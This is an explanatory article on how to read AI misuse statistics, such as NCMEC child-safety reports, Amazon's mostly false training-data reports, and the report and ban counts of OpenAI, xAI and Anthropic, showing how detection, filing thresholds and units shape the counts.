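# How to read AI misuse statistics when report counts depend on how hard developers look

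## What a misuse report counts and what it leaves out

AI misuse statistics count cases in which a person used an AI system for a purpose that the law or the developer's rules forbid, such as running a scam or trying to produce sexual images of children. Most of these counts come from the companies that build the systems, since few others can see what users type and upload. The companies publish how many accounts they have banned, how many operations they have disrupted and how many reports they have sent to the authorities. These numbers can rise because misuse has increased or because a company has looked harder, though journalists and legislators often take them as a measure of how much misuse there is.

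Between January and June 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sent 15,079 in the same period, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI might have eight times as much of this misuse, or it might just have more users, search more of what they do, or report kinds of cases that Anthropic does not. Neither company gives the number of conversations or uploads behind its total alongside that total.

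### Who publishes what

The clearinghouse is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports from the public and from online companies. Federal law requires a US company to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once it becomes aware of them on its services. The law does not require companies to look for any of these, and participation is correspondingly uneven. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report, but just over 300 did so, and five of those sent more than three quarters of the reports.

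Developers also publish their own figures. OpenAI and Anthropic keep transparency pages with half-yearly totals like the two above. Both also issue threat reports, which are accounts of investigations more than statistics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes two clusters of banned accounts in detail but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. Counts of police referrals are newer. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of users or conversations. Finally, laws in California and the European Union require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

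### From an upload to a statistic

Suppose a user uploads an abusive photograph to a chatbot and asks for a description of it, a pattern OpenAI's staff have seen on ChatGPT. Several things have to happen before that upload appears in any misuse count.

A misuse report can count only misuse that happens on a service the developer monitors. *Coverage*, the share of use that a developer monitors, is rarely obvious from outside. Anthropic writes that it runs its CSAM detection on its "first-party services", which leaves unclear whether detection also applies when somebody uses Claude through another company's product. For a model that users download and run on their own computers, coverage is zero.

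Next, the monitoring has to flag the photograph. *Sensitivity* is the share of monitored misuse that it flags, which depends on the tool. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, so it cannot detect new ones. For those, developers use a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an image is to be abusive. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier. Because known images are easier to detect, these counts don't establish that five sixths of the abusive images people upload to Claude are already known.

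Developers usually don't report a case as soon as software flags it. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), human experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, so their review can remove cases from the count but cannot add ones the classifier missed. The reviewers then apply a *filing threshold*, the rule that decides which flagged cases the developer reports. OpenAI's rule for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is broad and covers requests for such material as well as uploads. Its rule for threats of violence leaves much more to judgment.

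In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account after human review but did not alert the police, because reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained this decision and said the company would refer the same account under its revised criteria. The same conversations therefore count as a ban under either rule, but as a police referral only under the new one. (The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the name became public. That was a failure of sensitivity, which a different referral rule would not have fixed.) OpenAI made the 200 referrals of late 2026 under a looser rule than the one in force in June 2025, so even if it published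 the earlier figures, a comparison would mix the effect of the rule change with any change in the threats.

Legislators can also change the reporting threshold. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to report beyond CSAM to enticement and trafficking, and CyberTipline reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC credits the Act with giving "a more realistic reflection" of a volume that already existed, and does not present the increase as a rise in the crime.

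A misuse count depends on the unit the developer chooses. OpenAI's notes on child-safety reporting say that it may file several reports about one user or file, that one report may contain several files, and that follow-up reports on the most serious cases also count. Its 126,597 reports therefore do not represent 126,597 people. Anthropic changed its unit between editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition gave 5,005 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2025, while the July edition gives 15,079 "reports" for the first half of 2026. Because the units differ, these figures do not show a tripling. Threat reports use larger units. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of "over 40 networks" since February 2024, and a network may consist of many accounts. Duplicates inflate file counts in particular. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images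 in 2025, and fewer than half were unique.

### The arithmetic

These steps fit into one line:

R = N × m × c × s × q + F

R is the *report count*, the number of cases a developer files or publishes in a period. N is the volume of use, measured in conversations. m is *prevalence*, the share of all use that is misuse, whether or not anyone detects it. c is coverage, and s is sensitivity. q is the share of flagged misuse that the developer files, which reflects both the reviewers' judgment and the filing threshold. F is the number of false reports, those that turn out not to involve misuse. For simplicity, each case of misuse here is one conversation and leads to at most one report.

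Now take two invented developers with 10 million conversations each, and leave false reports aside for the moment.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Prevalence (m) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Cases of misuse | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Coverage (c) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cases on monitored services | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cases flagged | 7,200 | 1,000 |
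| Share filed (q) | 1 | 0.5 |
| True reports | 7,200 | 500 |

B has five times as much misuse as A but about a fourteenth as many reports. A newspaper that ranked them by report count would name A as the problem. It could not notice the mistake, because B's other 49,500 cases, which criminologists would call its dark figure, are not in any report.

Anyone who knew c, s and q could recover the true number of cases by dividing the number of reports by the product of the three. That product is 0.72 for A, so its 7,200 reports imply 10,000 cases. For B it is 0.01, so 500 reports imply 50,000 cases. In practice, sensitivity is hard to measure because doing so requires finding the misuse that monitoring missed. Where monitoring is weak, a small error in the combined rate also changes the estimate a lot. If B's rate were really 0.02, the same 500 reports would imply 25,000 cases; if it were 0.005,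 they would imply 100,000.

Multiplying by coverage, c, is correct only if misuse is as common on unmonitored services as on monitored ones, and people who misuse these services have a reason to prefer unmonitored ones. Suppose half of A's misuse takes place in the tenth of its traffic that A does not monitor. A's true reports then fall from 7,200 to 4,000, even though its prevalence, coverage and sensitivity are unchanged.

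False reports, by contrast, raise the count. *Precision* is the share of filed reports that prove to be real cases, and the total doesn't show it either. If B, out of caution, filed 9,500 mistaken reports along with its 500 true ones, it would publish a count of 10,000 and overtake A, though only one report in twenty would be correct. Large values of F do occur. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, recounts that Amazon attributed a high percentage of false positives in its scans to a deliberately over-inclusive threshold.

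A better tool can shrink a count for the same reason. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier to partner companies. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). If an older tool flagged 1,000 images, 400 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 400, and the share of correct flags would rise from 40% to 77%. A company that filed every flag without review would see its reports drop by almost half, even though its users behaved the same way and it caught just as many abusive images.

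Even when precision is high, some reports may be of little use. NCMEC calls a report actionable when it contains enough information for the police or a hosting company to act on. More than a tenth of the reports companies sent in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. Such a report can be true, and it adds one to R like any other.

### When one factor moves another

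So far we have considered each factor separately, but they affect each other, and a developer that starts to take misuse seriously may change several of them at once.

Suppose B adopts A's monitoring and filing rule. Its combined rate rises from 0.01 to 0.72, and its reports rise from 500 to 36,000, with no change in user behaviour. Then suppose the resulting bans drive away half of the abusers. Prevalence falls to 0.25%, and B files 18,000 reports, which is still 36 times its original count even though misuse has halved. The count might keep falling as more abusers leave, and a reader who saw only that decline could not tell whether misuse had fallen or B was looking less hard.

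Banning a user or refusing a request may not end the abuse. OpenAI writes that people it has banned for illegal activity open new accounts, which its investigators then have to find, so one person can produce several bans. Other users seem to carry on elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports on such work, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports also described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran on their own machines.

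This is a single case, it rests on the operators' own account, and they left because of a refusal, not monitoring. Still, it makes displacement more than a theoretical worry. When misuse moves this way, its prevalence falls at the developer that turned it away and rises at another developer, or on private machines where nobody counts it. OpenAI learned of the wider effort only because one participant kept using ChatGPT for office work.

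## Amazon's 1.1 million reports and the 4,376 that were confirmed

In the invented example above, developer B makes nineteen false reports for every true one. In 2025, Amazon's scan of AI training data produced about 250 false reports for every true one, and for half a year newspapers and senators cited the resulting count as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

NCMEC began counting reports connected with generative AI in 2023. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the count at 4,700 for that year and 67,000 for 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives more than 1.5 million for 2025, 1.1 million of them from a single account called Amazon AI Services.

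### What Amazon was doing

Companies train AI models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it copied from the public web, which contains some CSAM. A model that learns from such images may become better at producing them, so Amazon scanned its data before training. Amazon writes that it checked billions of publicly available items for matches with known CSAM. It removed each match and reported it to NCMEC.

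These matches can be wrong. An exact digital fingerprint changes completely when somebody crops or compresses a picture, so scanners often use perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints. The operator decides how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A loose setting catches altered copies of known images, but also innocent pictures that resemble them. According to The Star, Amazon had chosen a loose setting to avoid missing anything. Nobody at Amazon checked the matches before reporting them, although human reviewers do verify matches on Amazon Photos, its picture storage service.

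The loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning a dataset, because deleting a harmless picture from a collection of billions does almost no harm. But Amazon used the same threshold to decide which pictures to report to a clearinghouse for child abuse, where a mistake does more harm.

Even a fairly accurate scanner could produce this many false reports. If "billions" means two billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. Amazon eventually confirmed CSAM in only about one item in 460,000, so false reports far outnumbered confirmed ones.

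### How the count became a flood of AI images

The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), a reprint of a July 2025 New York Times article, cites 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM for the first half of 2025. Amazon filed 380,000 of them, OpenAI filed 75,000, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, filed fewer than 30. John Shehan, a senior NCMEC official, told the newspaper that the companies filing the most reports are typically the ones that look hardest. This is a more plausible explanation for the gap than Amazon's tools generating more than 12,000 times as many such images as Stability AI's.

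According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the Times ran a correction a day later, saying that the figure covered attempts to create material as well as the material itself. That description was still wrong for nearly four fifths of the reports.

Later that month Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill to encourage AI developers to screen their training data for known CSAM. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites the half-year figure as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". But most of the reports in that figure were made because Amazon was already screening its training data, as the bill recommends. If the bill worked, more companies would screen their data and the number of reports would rise again.

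NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) reported that AI-related reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. It gave no breakdown and didn't explain why the 2025 figure was lower than the one in the Times. Shehan said in it that NCMEC's statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

In December, Lauren Coffren, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that part of the increase came from a handful of AI companies that had started to screen for known CSAM (Coffren, 2025, *Testimony of Lauren Coffren*). Yet in a footnote to the same passage, she treats the volume of these detections as a sign of "the prevalence of offenders utilizing AI technology to exploit children". That doesn't follow in Amazon's case, because Amazon was scanning web data and no offender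 was using its AI. The testimony also lists ways offenders use generative AI, from chatbots that pose as a child to apps that undress people in photographs, but most of the reports Coffren was describing were unrelated to these uses.

### One checkbox for everything

Amazon explained its reports in January 2026, when its spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. About 99.97% of them came from scanning training data.

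On the day Bloomberg published, Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC and put much of the blame on its reporting form. The form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which, according to NCMEC's technical documentation, is for files a company believes to be AI-generated. But in interviews for an earlier study, Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had found that companies used it to mean different things. One company might tick the box because its model had produced a new abusive image, another because a user had typed a request for one or had uploaded an existing one with a prompt. Amazon ticked it for photographs it had found while building a model. The form also has a free-text field where a company can explain a report, but Amazon was filing more than 2,000 reports a day, presumably by machine.

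NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of a rebuild of its reporting system that would take several years and allow finer categories. It added that no form can help if companies leave out the details, and that Amazon's reports had not even included the file in question or its hash value. Better checkboxes would have separated found images from generated ones, but they would not have exposed the false positives, which NCMEC said it had learned about only a week earlier.

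Pfefferkorn also missed those in her original letter. She assumed that all 380,000 reports were genuine matches with known CSAM, then added an update the next day saying that many seemed not to involve CSAM at all. Bloomberg's headline about a "high volume" of abuse material in Amazon's data also turned out to be inaccurate once Amazon had checked.

### The recount

In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) gave the results of a human review. Of the 1,098,047 reports from the 2025 scan, reviewers had confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. Precision was therefore

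4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%, which is one correct report in about 250. The scan accounted for 98% of all the reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed that year, but only about a sixth of the 26,500 that Amazon counts as confirmed. The review was Amazon's own. NCMEC could not have done it from the original reports, because they didn't include the pictures.

The 4,376 confirmed reports were of images of real children that somebody had put on the web. No one had used an AI system to make or look for these images, so even the confirmed reports are not cases of AI misuse. A reader who wants to measure AI misuse with the formula from the previous section has to count all 1.1 million reports in F, the false reports.

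NCMEC nevertheless kept the figure of 1.5 million AI-related reports in its full report for 2025. It says there that 1.1 million of them were Amazon's detections of "potential" CSAM in training data, but gives no false positive rate.

### What the remaining reports describe

NCMEC has published a breakdown of the AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon AI Services. All the figures are minimums.

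| What the report describes | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI, without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but too little information to say how | 133,000 |

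These add up to 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves about 400,000. Rounding could explain a few thousand of the 70,000 difference, but hardly all of it. At least a third of the non-Amazon reports don't show what people were doing with AI, because 133,000 were too vague to classify.

The July headline was about AI-generated images, but only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly describe those, about one in 200 of the 1.5 million. NCMEC's full report gives a broader figure of 182,000 for offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material, which is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. Four fifths of that figure comes from the fourth row, which NCMEC describes as users altering or manipulating files. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), which summarises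 the same data, describes users who "engage with or alter" a file. That wording could include someone who uploaded an old abusive photograph to a chatbot and did nothing more with it, so the 182,000 may partly count people who possess old material rather than AI-generated images.

None of this means that AI-generated CSAM is rare or that it isn't increasing. NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that investigates abuse imagery, identified 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the first half of 2024, according to The Star. These counts also depend on how much material analysts see, but they are better evidence of a rise than counts based on a checkbox with several meanings, because someone has classified each file as AI-generated.

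The 12,000 training-data reports in the first row are hard to reconcile with what an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg two months earlier, that companies other than Amazon had together made just "a handful of reports" of this kind. The official may have been comparing them with Amazon's million, of which 12,000 is only about 1%, or NCMEC may have sorted the reports properly only after the interview. The later figure is more reliable because it comes from an itemised count. After the retraction, Amazon no longer accounts for most training-data reports, as those from other companies outnumber its confirmed ones by almost three to one. A similar review might reduce the 12,000 as well.

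### Credit for looking, blame for reporting

Amazon checked its data before training on it and removed the suspected CSAM it found. A company that hadn't checked would have filed no reports and stayed out of the news. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan training data and had reported suspected CSAM from it. Meta and Anthropic said that they search for it too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any. Many other companies seem to have started late. A data scientist at Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, described a "big shift in the last year" in the number of people asking for help with cleaning datasets.

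Amazon also filed these reports separately from its others, through their own channel, so anyone can now subtract them from the total. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes a statement from Amazon saying it warned NCMEC when it set up the channel in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on.

The case against Amazon is that an empty report isn't useful even if it comes with a warning. The Washington Times (2026) quotes NCMEC's finding that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" in 2025. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. In January 2026 Amazon was still telling journalists that it lacked the necessary data because of how it had obtained the material. By April it had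 found web addresses for confirmed images, where available, and passed them on, so it was able to get some of the information.

For the 4,376 real images, the delay may have done harm. NCMEC can ask a website to take an image down only if it knows where the image is, and once it sends a notice, removal takes 2.6 days on average. Some of the images Amazon detected in early 2025 may have stayed online a year longer than necessary.

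US law did little to discourage such reports. Grassley (2026), in a letter that quotes NCMEC, points out that the law does not specify what information a report must contain. A company can face penalties and public disgrace for missing a real case, but few consequences for sending an empty report. Banks file doubtful reports of suspicious payments for much the same reason. Amazon still deserves credit for scanning, but it was at fault for sending NCMEC unchecked matches without the details that would have made the correct ones useful.

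### The Senate inquiry

Grassley began his inquiry by sending that letter to NCMEC on 2 March 2026. It cites the 440,419 reports as a sign that AI-related cases are "skyrocketing", and a footnote on the next page cites the Bloomberg article that had explained most of those reports.

After NCMEC replied, Grassley wrote in April to Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, Grindr, Roblox, xAI and Amazon, which together filed 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total. NCMEC had complained of both too much reporting and too little. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. Only 4% of Grindr's reports included a location, down from 35% the year before. Roblox filed far fewer reports of one especially violent form of exploitation than the public filed about Roblox. Meta (2026) replied that it was "disappointed" by NCMEC's description of its reporting.

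An inquiry into report quality can cover only companies that send reports. NCMEC's list of poor reporters includes only companies that sent at least 100 reports in the year, so a company that never looked for CSAM could not appear on it.

The inquiry got results. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) summarises an August letter in which NCMEC credits all eight companies with substantial improvements. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with location data, and TikTok reduced irrelevant material. At Amazon, people now review matches from the public web before the company files them, and the reports include the file, its name and the address where Amazon found it.

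These improvements will distort the next comparison between years. If Amazon had reviewed its matches before reporting them in 2025, it would have filed 4,376 reports from the scan instead of 1,098,047, which is 99.6% fewer for the same images on the web. The AI-related total for 2026 may therefore drop steeply, and a reader who doesn't know why could mistake the drop for a decline in abuse.

The category's meaning was still unsettled in June 2026, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC to define what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus". He also requested separate counts, for every year since 2023, of reports that involve chatbot conversations and reports that involve AI-generated CSAM (Ossoff, 2026).

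## Reports and bans published by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Amazon's 1.1 million reports came from a scan of web data, so they don't measure what people do with AI. The reports that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic send to NCMEC mostly concern their own users, which makes them a better guide to misuse. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, 134 times as many.

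### OpenAI's child-safety reports

OpenAI counts both its reports and the pieces of content in them, such as images and videos. The 2024 figures below come from a letter that OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada wrote to two senators (Park, 2024). The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's half-yearly report on child safety, and the 2026 figures from its transparency page.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
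|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports from OpenAI rose 79-fold in the first year and by 69% in the second. The number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold in the first year, because the average report contained more than three pieces in 2024 and just under one in 2025. OpenAI seems to have changed what it puts into a report, and that change alone makes first-year growth look more than three times as large when measured in reports as in pieces of content.

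OpenAI may have started to report typed requests. Park mentions only reports about CSAM that people tried to upload to OpenAI's image tools, but by September 2025 OpenAI was reporting requests as well as uploads. A typed request may come without any image, so reporting requests would lower the average number of pieces per report. It would also raise the number of reports even if users behaved as before. However, Park may have left requests out of a short description. OpenAI may also have stopped grouping several uploads into one report.

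User growth must explain part of the rise, but it can hardly explain most of the rise in the first year. ChatGPT already had a very large audience in early 2024, and its use would have had to be 79 times as high a year later for growth alone to explain the increase.

People also gained new ways to upload pictures. OpenAI opened its video generator, Sora, to a wider public in December 2024, but at first let only a small group of users upload images or videos of people. When OpenAI adds a feature like this, people who already have abusive images can use them in another place, and OpenAI can find them there. OpenAI may also have expanded its monitoring. In 2024, according to Park, it used detection software from Thorn on uploads to its image tools. A year later it described running Thorn's classifier on uploads to its products in general. Only the wording may have changed, and OpenAI was already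 checking nearly all image uploads in 2024 against a list of explicit pictures that young people had asked NCMEC to help remove.

The effect of review capacity is even harder to estimate. A shortage of human reviewers can hold down the number of reports. Doubling the number of reviewers in 2024 could have doubled OpenAI's reports if the company had a backlog, but more reviewers would have made no difference if it had none. OpenAI publishes its report counts without figures for staff, backlog or uploads.

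These causes multiply, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects a real increase in the rate of misuse. Suppose that use grew fivefold over the first year and the share of conversations with an uploaded image tripled. Together they would explain a 15-fold rise, and other causes would have to explain a further factor of about five. If use instead grew eightfold and the share of conversations with images fivefold, the remaining factor would be only two, and a change in what OpenAI reports could easily account for it. These growth figures are invented, but the public data don't rule out either version.

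In the second year, reports and pieces of content both rose by 69%, so OpenAI probably packaged its reports the same way in both periods. An ordinary increase in use could account for the entire rise. If monitored use grew by more than 69%, OpenAI filed fewer reports per conversation in 2026 than in 2025.

The next comparison will be harder to interpret because OpenAI introduced warnings in November 2026 that interrupt attempts to find abusive material on ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes how they work. OpenAI removes the conversation, pauses the user's access for 24 hours and points them towards help. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Under the policy OpenAI published in 2025, it reports and bans anyone who tries to generate or upload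 such material. Someone who only searches for it may fall outside that policy, in which case the warnings wouldn't replace any reports. The count will fall if the warnings do replace some reports, but it will also fall if they persuade people to stop trying, and nobody will be able to distinguish these causes using the total alone.

### xAI's reports and their quality

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent NCMEC over 135,000 reports in 2025 and had already sent over 127,000 in 2026 by 22 April. These figures come from a letter by xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, Fernández (2026), in reply to the Senate inquiry. The daily average rose from about 370 reports to about 1,130.

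NCMEC says more than half of the reports it received from xAI in 2025 lacked enough information to work out where the offence had happened, which made them of little use to the police. It says the same of two other AI companies, Character Technologies and Invoke AI. NCMEC doesn't name the companies that sent the 133,000 AI-related reports that were too vague to classify.

According to Fernández, NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked useful details. By 10 January 2026, xAI had resubmitted more complete reports on 28,255 users. It also rebuilt its software so that every new report includes the user's name, email address and phone number where available, and added network addresses that help locate the user. NCMEC confirms that xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

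The correction may have inflated the 2026 count by repeating cases from 2025. If xAI filed one new report for each of the 28,255 users, and all of these are in the 2026 total, removing them would leave a daily average of about 880, still more than twice the 2025 figure. So resubmission alone probably doesn't explain the rise, although one user can be the subject of several reports, in which case more reports would need to be removed.

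The count doesn't reflect the improvement in quality. Under half of the 2025 reports, or fewer than 185 a day, had enough information to locate the offence. If nearly all of the 2026 reports had enough, police forces received about six times as many usable reports per day, while the published daily count only tripled.

### Anthropic's reports and the problem with rankings

Anthropic's figures are much smaller. The company reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), then 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Its figure for the first half of 2026, 15,079, counts reports rather than pieces of content.

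During the first two periods, Anthropic described only hash matching, which detects known images. By the third, it had added classifiers, so it could also detect new ones. The obvious explanation for the eightfold jump in late 2025 is therefore that Anthropic's detection had improved.

The 2026 figures cast doubt on this, because the classifier for new images accounts for only 13% of the reports. If the proportion was similar in late 2025, classifiers found about 670 of the 5,005 pieces. The remaining 4,300 or so are still seven times the previous half-year's total, and most of them would have come from the hash matching that Anthropic was already using. Claude may have had many more users, people may have uploaded many more pictures, or Anthropic may have scanned more of its services or used longer lists of known images. The classifiers may also have led reviewers to accounts that contained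 known images as well, in which case they contributed to more than 13% of the reports. Anthropic doesn't say which of these happened.

(Even the 2026 total doesn't quite add up. Anthropic lists 193 further reports about grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, which brings the three categories to 14,825. That leaves 254 reports without a category.)

The three companies' 2026 report counts are affected by several things that have little to do with how badly their users behave. xAI sent more reports in sixteen weeks than OpenAI sent in six months, and Anthropic sent far fewer than either. OpenAI reports typed requests for abusive material, while Anthropic's categories have no separate line for them. Fernández writes that xAI monitors "public interactions" with Grok, so some of what xAI counts may have taken place in public, where it is easier to find.

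The choice of unit can also change the result by a large factor. OpenAI's 947 reports from early 2024 contained 3,252 pieces of content, nearly eight times Anthropic's 421 pieces from later that year. A journalist who overlooked the difference in units could compare 947 with 421 and conclude that OpenAI's total was only about twice as large.

Even if the developers counted in the same units, a ranking would need to account for how much people use each product. OpenAI sent 8.4 times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If people uploaded 20 times as many pictures to OpenAI's products as to Anthropic's, OpenAI's rate of reports per upload was less than half of Anthropic's, and ranking by rate would reverse the ranking by count. If they uploaded only four times as many, OpenAI's rate was about twice Anthropic's.

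Companies' figures can be hard to compare even when they use a common reporting format. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires companies to fill in standard templates about the content they restrict and the accounts they suspend. OpenAI warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that the data "may not be directly comparable across services or reporting periods". It explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, each counted separately, and that it enters warnings to users under the heading for suspensions. OpenAI's figures cover all of 2025 and include ChatGPT, Sora and a developer forum, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and only from May to December.

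### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, which is far larger than the number of cases it reports to NCMEC. It also publishes how often banned users appeal and how often it reverses the ban.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
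| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

If these figures tracked misuse, misuse of Claude would have fallen by more than a third in early 2025 and then risen more than sixteenfold within a year, which is hard to believe.

For the first two periods, the only grounds for a ban that Anthropic mentions are violations of its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses. From the second half of 2025, it also mentions its consumer terms, commercial terms and rule about which countries may use Claude. The additional grounds could explain some of the doubling in late 2025, if Anthropic had not already been counting such bans under the older description. They can't explain the rise from 1.45 million to 11.4 million, because the grounds were the same in both periods.

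Anthropic gives no reason for that rise. Mistaken bans seem to have become more common, since 11% of appeals succeeded in early 2026, up from 3% in the previous half-year, though Anthropic may instead have become more lenient. But mistakes can't account for most of the increase either. If 11% of all bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million accounts, leaving more than 10 million correct bans. The true share could be lower, because wrongly banned people have more reason to appeal, or higher, because many of them may never appeal.

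A change in enforcement could have produced the increase quickly. Anthropic finds violations with classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each detect a specific kind of harm. A new classifier can add a category of bans in its first week. One person can also open ten thousand accounts with a script, and Anthropic can ban them all while stopping only that person.

Some of the bans may not concern misuse. A person who uses Claude to write a wedding speech in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer the service breaks the rule on supported countries, even though the speech is harmless. Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million banned accounts by reason, so outsiders can't tell whether such accounts are 1% of the total or most of it. A breakdown would make the figure much more useful, and Anthropic presumably knows why it closed each account.

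### Can shares replace counts?

Counts depend heavily on detection, but shares don't if closer monitoring increases detection of every type of attacker by the same proportion. For example, if a developer doubles its monitoring and finds twice as many dangerous attackers and twice as many harmless amateurs, the share of dangerous attackers stays the same. Under that condition, a change in the share should reflect a change in the attackers.

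In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts that counted as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

The study includes only accounts that Anthropic banned after its automated safeguards or investigators detected them. Their activity also had to be detailed enough for the researchers to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The 832 accounts are therefore not a random sample of attackers who use Claude, or even of those Anthropic banned. For example, an amateur who asked two suspicious questions and gave up would probably not have left enough detail to be included.

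The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Up to 35 points for the threat, which includes how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they were and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude itself graded the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
- Up to 35 points for vulnerability, which means how much the model could help with the harm and how risky the interface was. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and direct access for other software score highest because they can automate actions.
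- Up to 30 points for impact, based on the scores of Anthropic's safety classifiers and on investigators' judgment of the actual or possible consequences.

Better detection can change this score even for the same person. Suppose someone asks Claude for a script that copies files from a network. An investigator who sees only the request may give it few points for impact. If the investigator traces the script to a hacked company, the same request will score higher. So better investigations by Anthropic could move accounts from low to medium risk even if their owners did nothing different.

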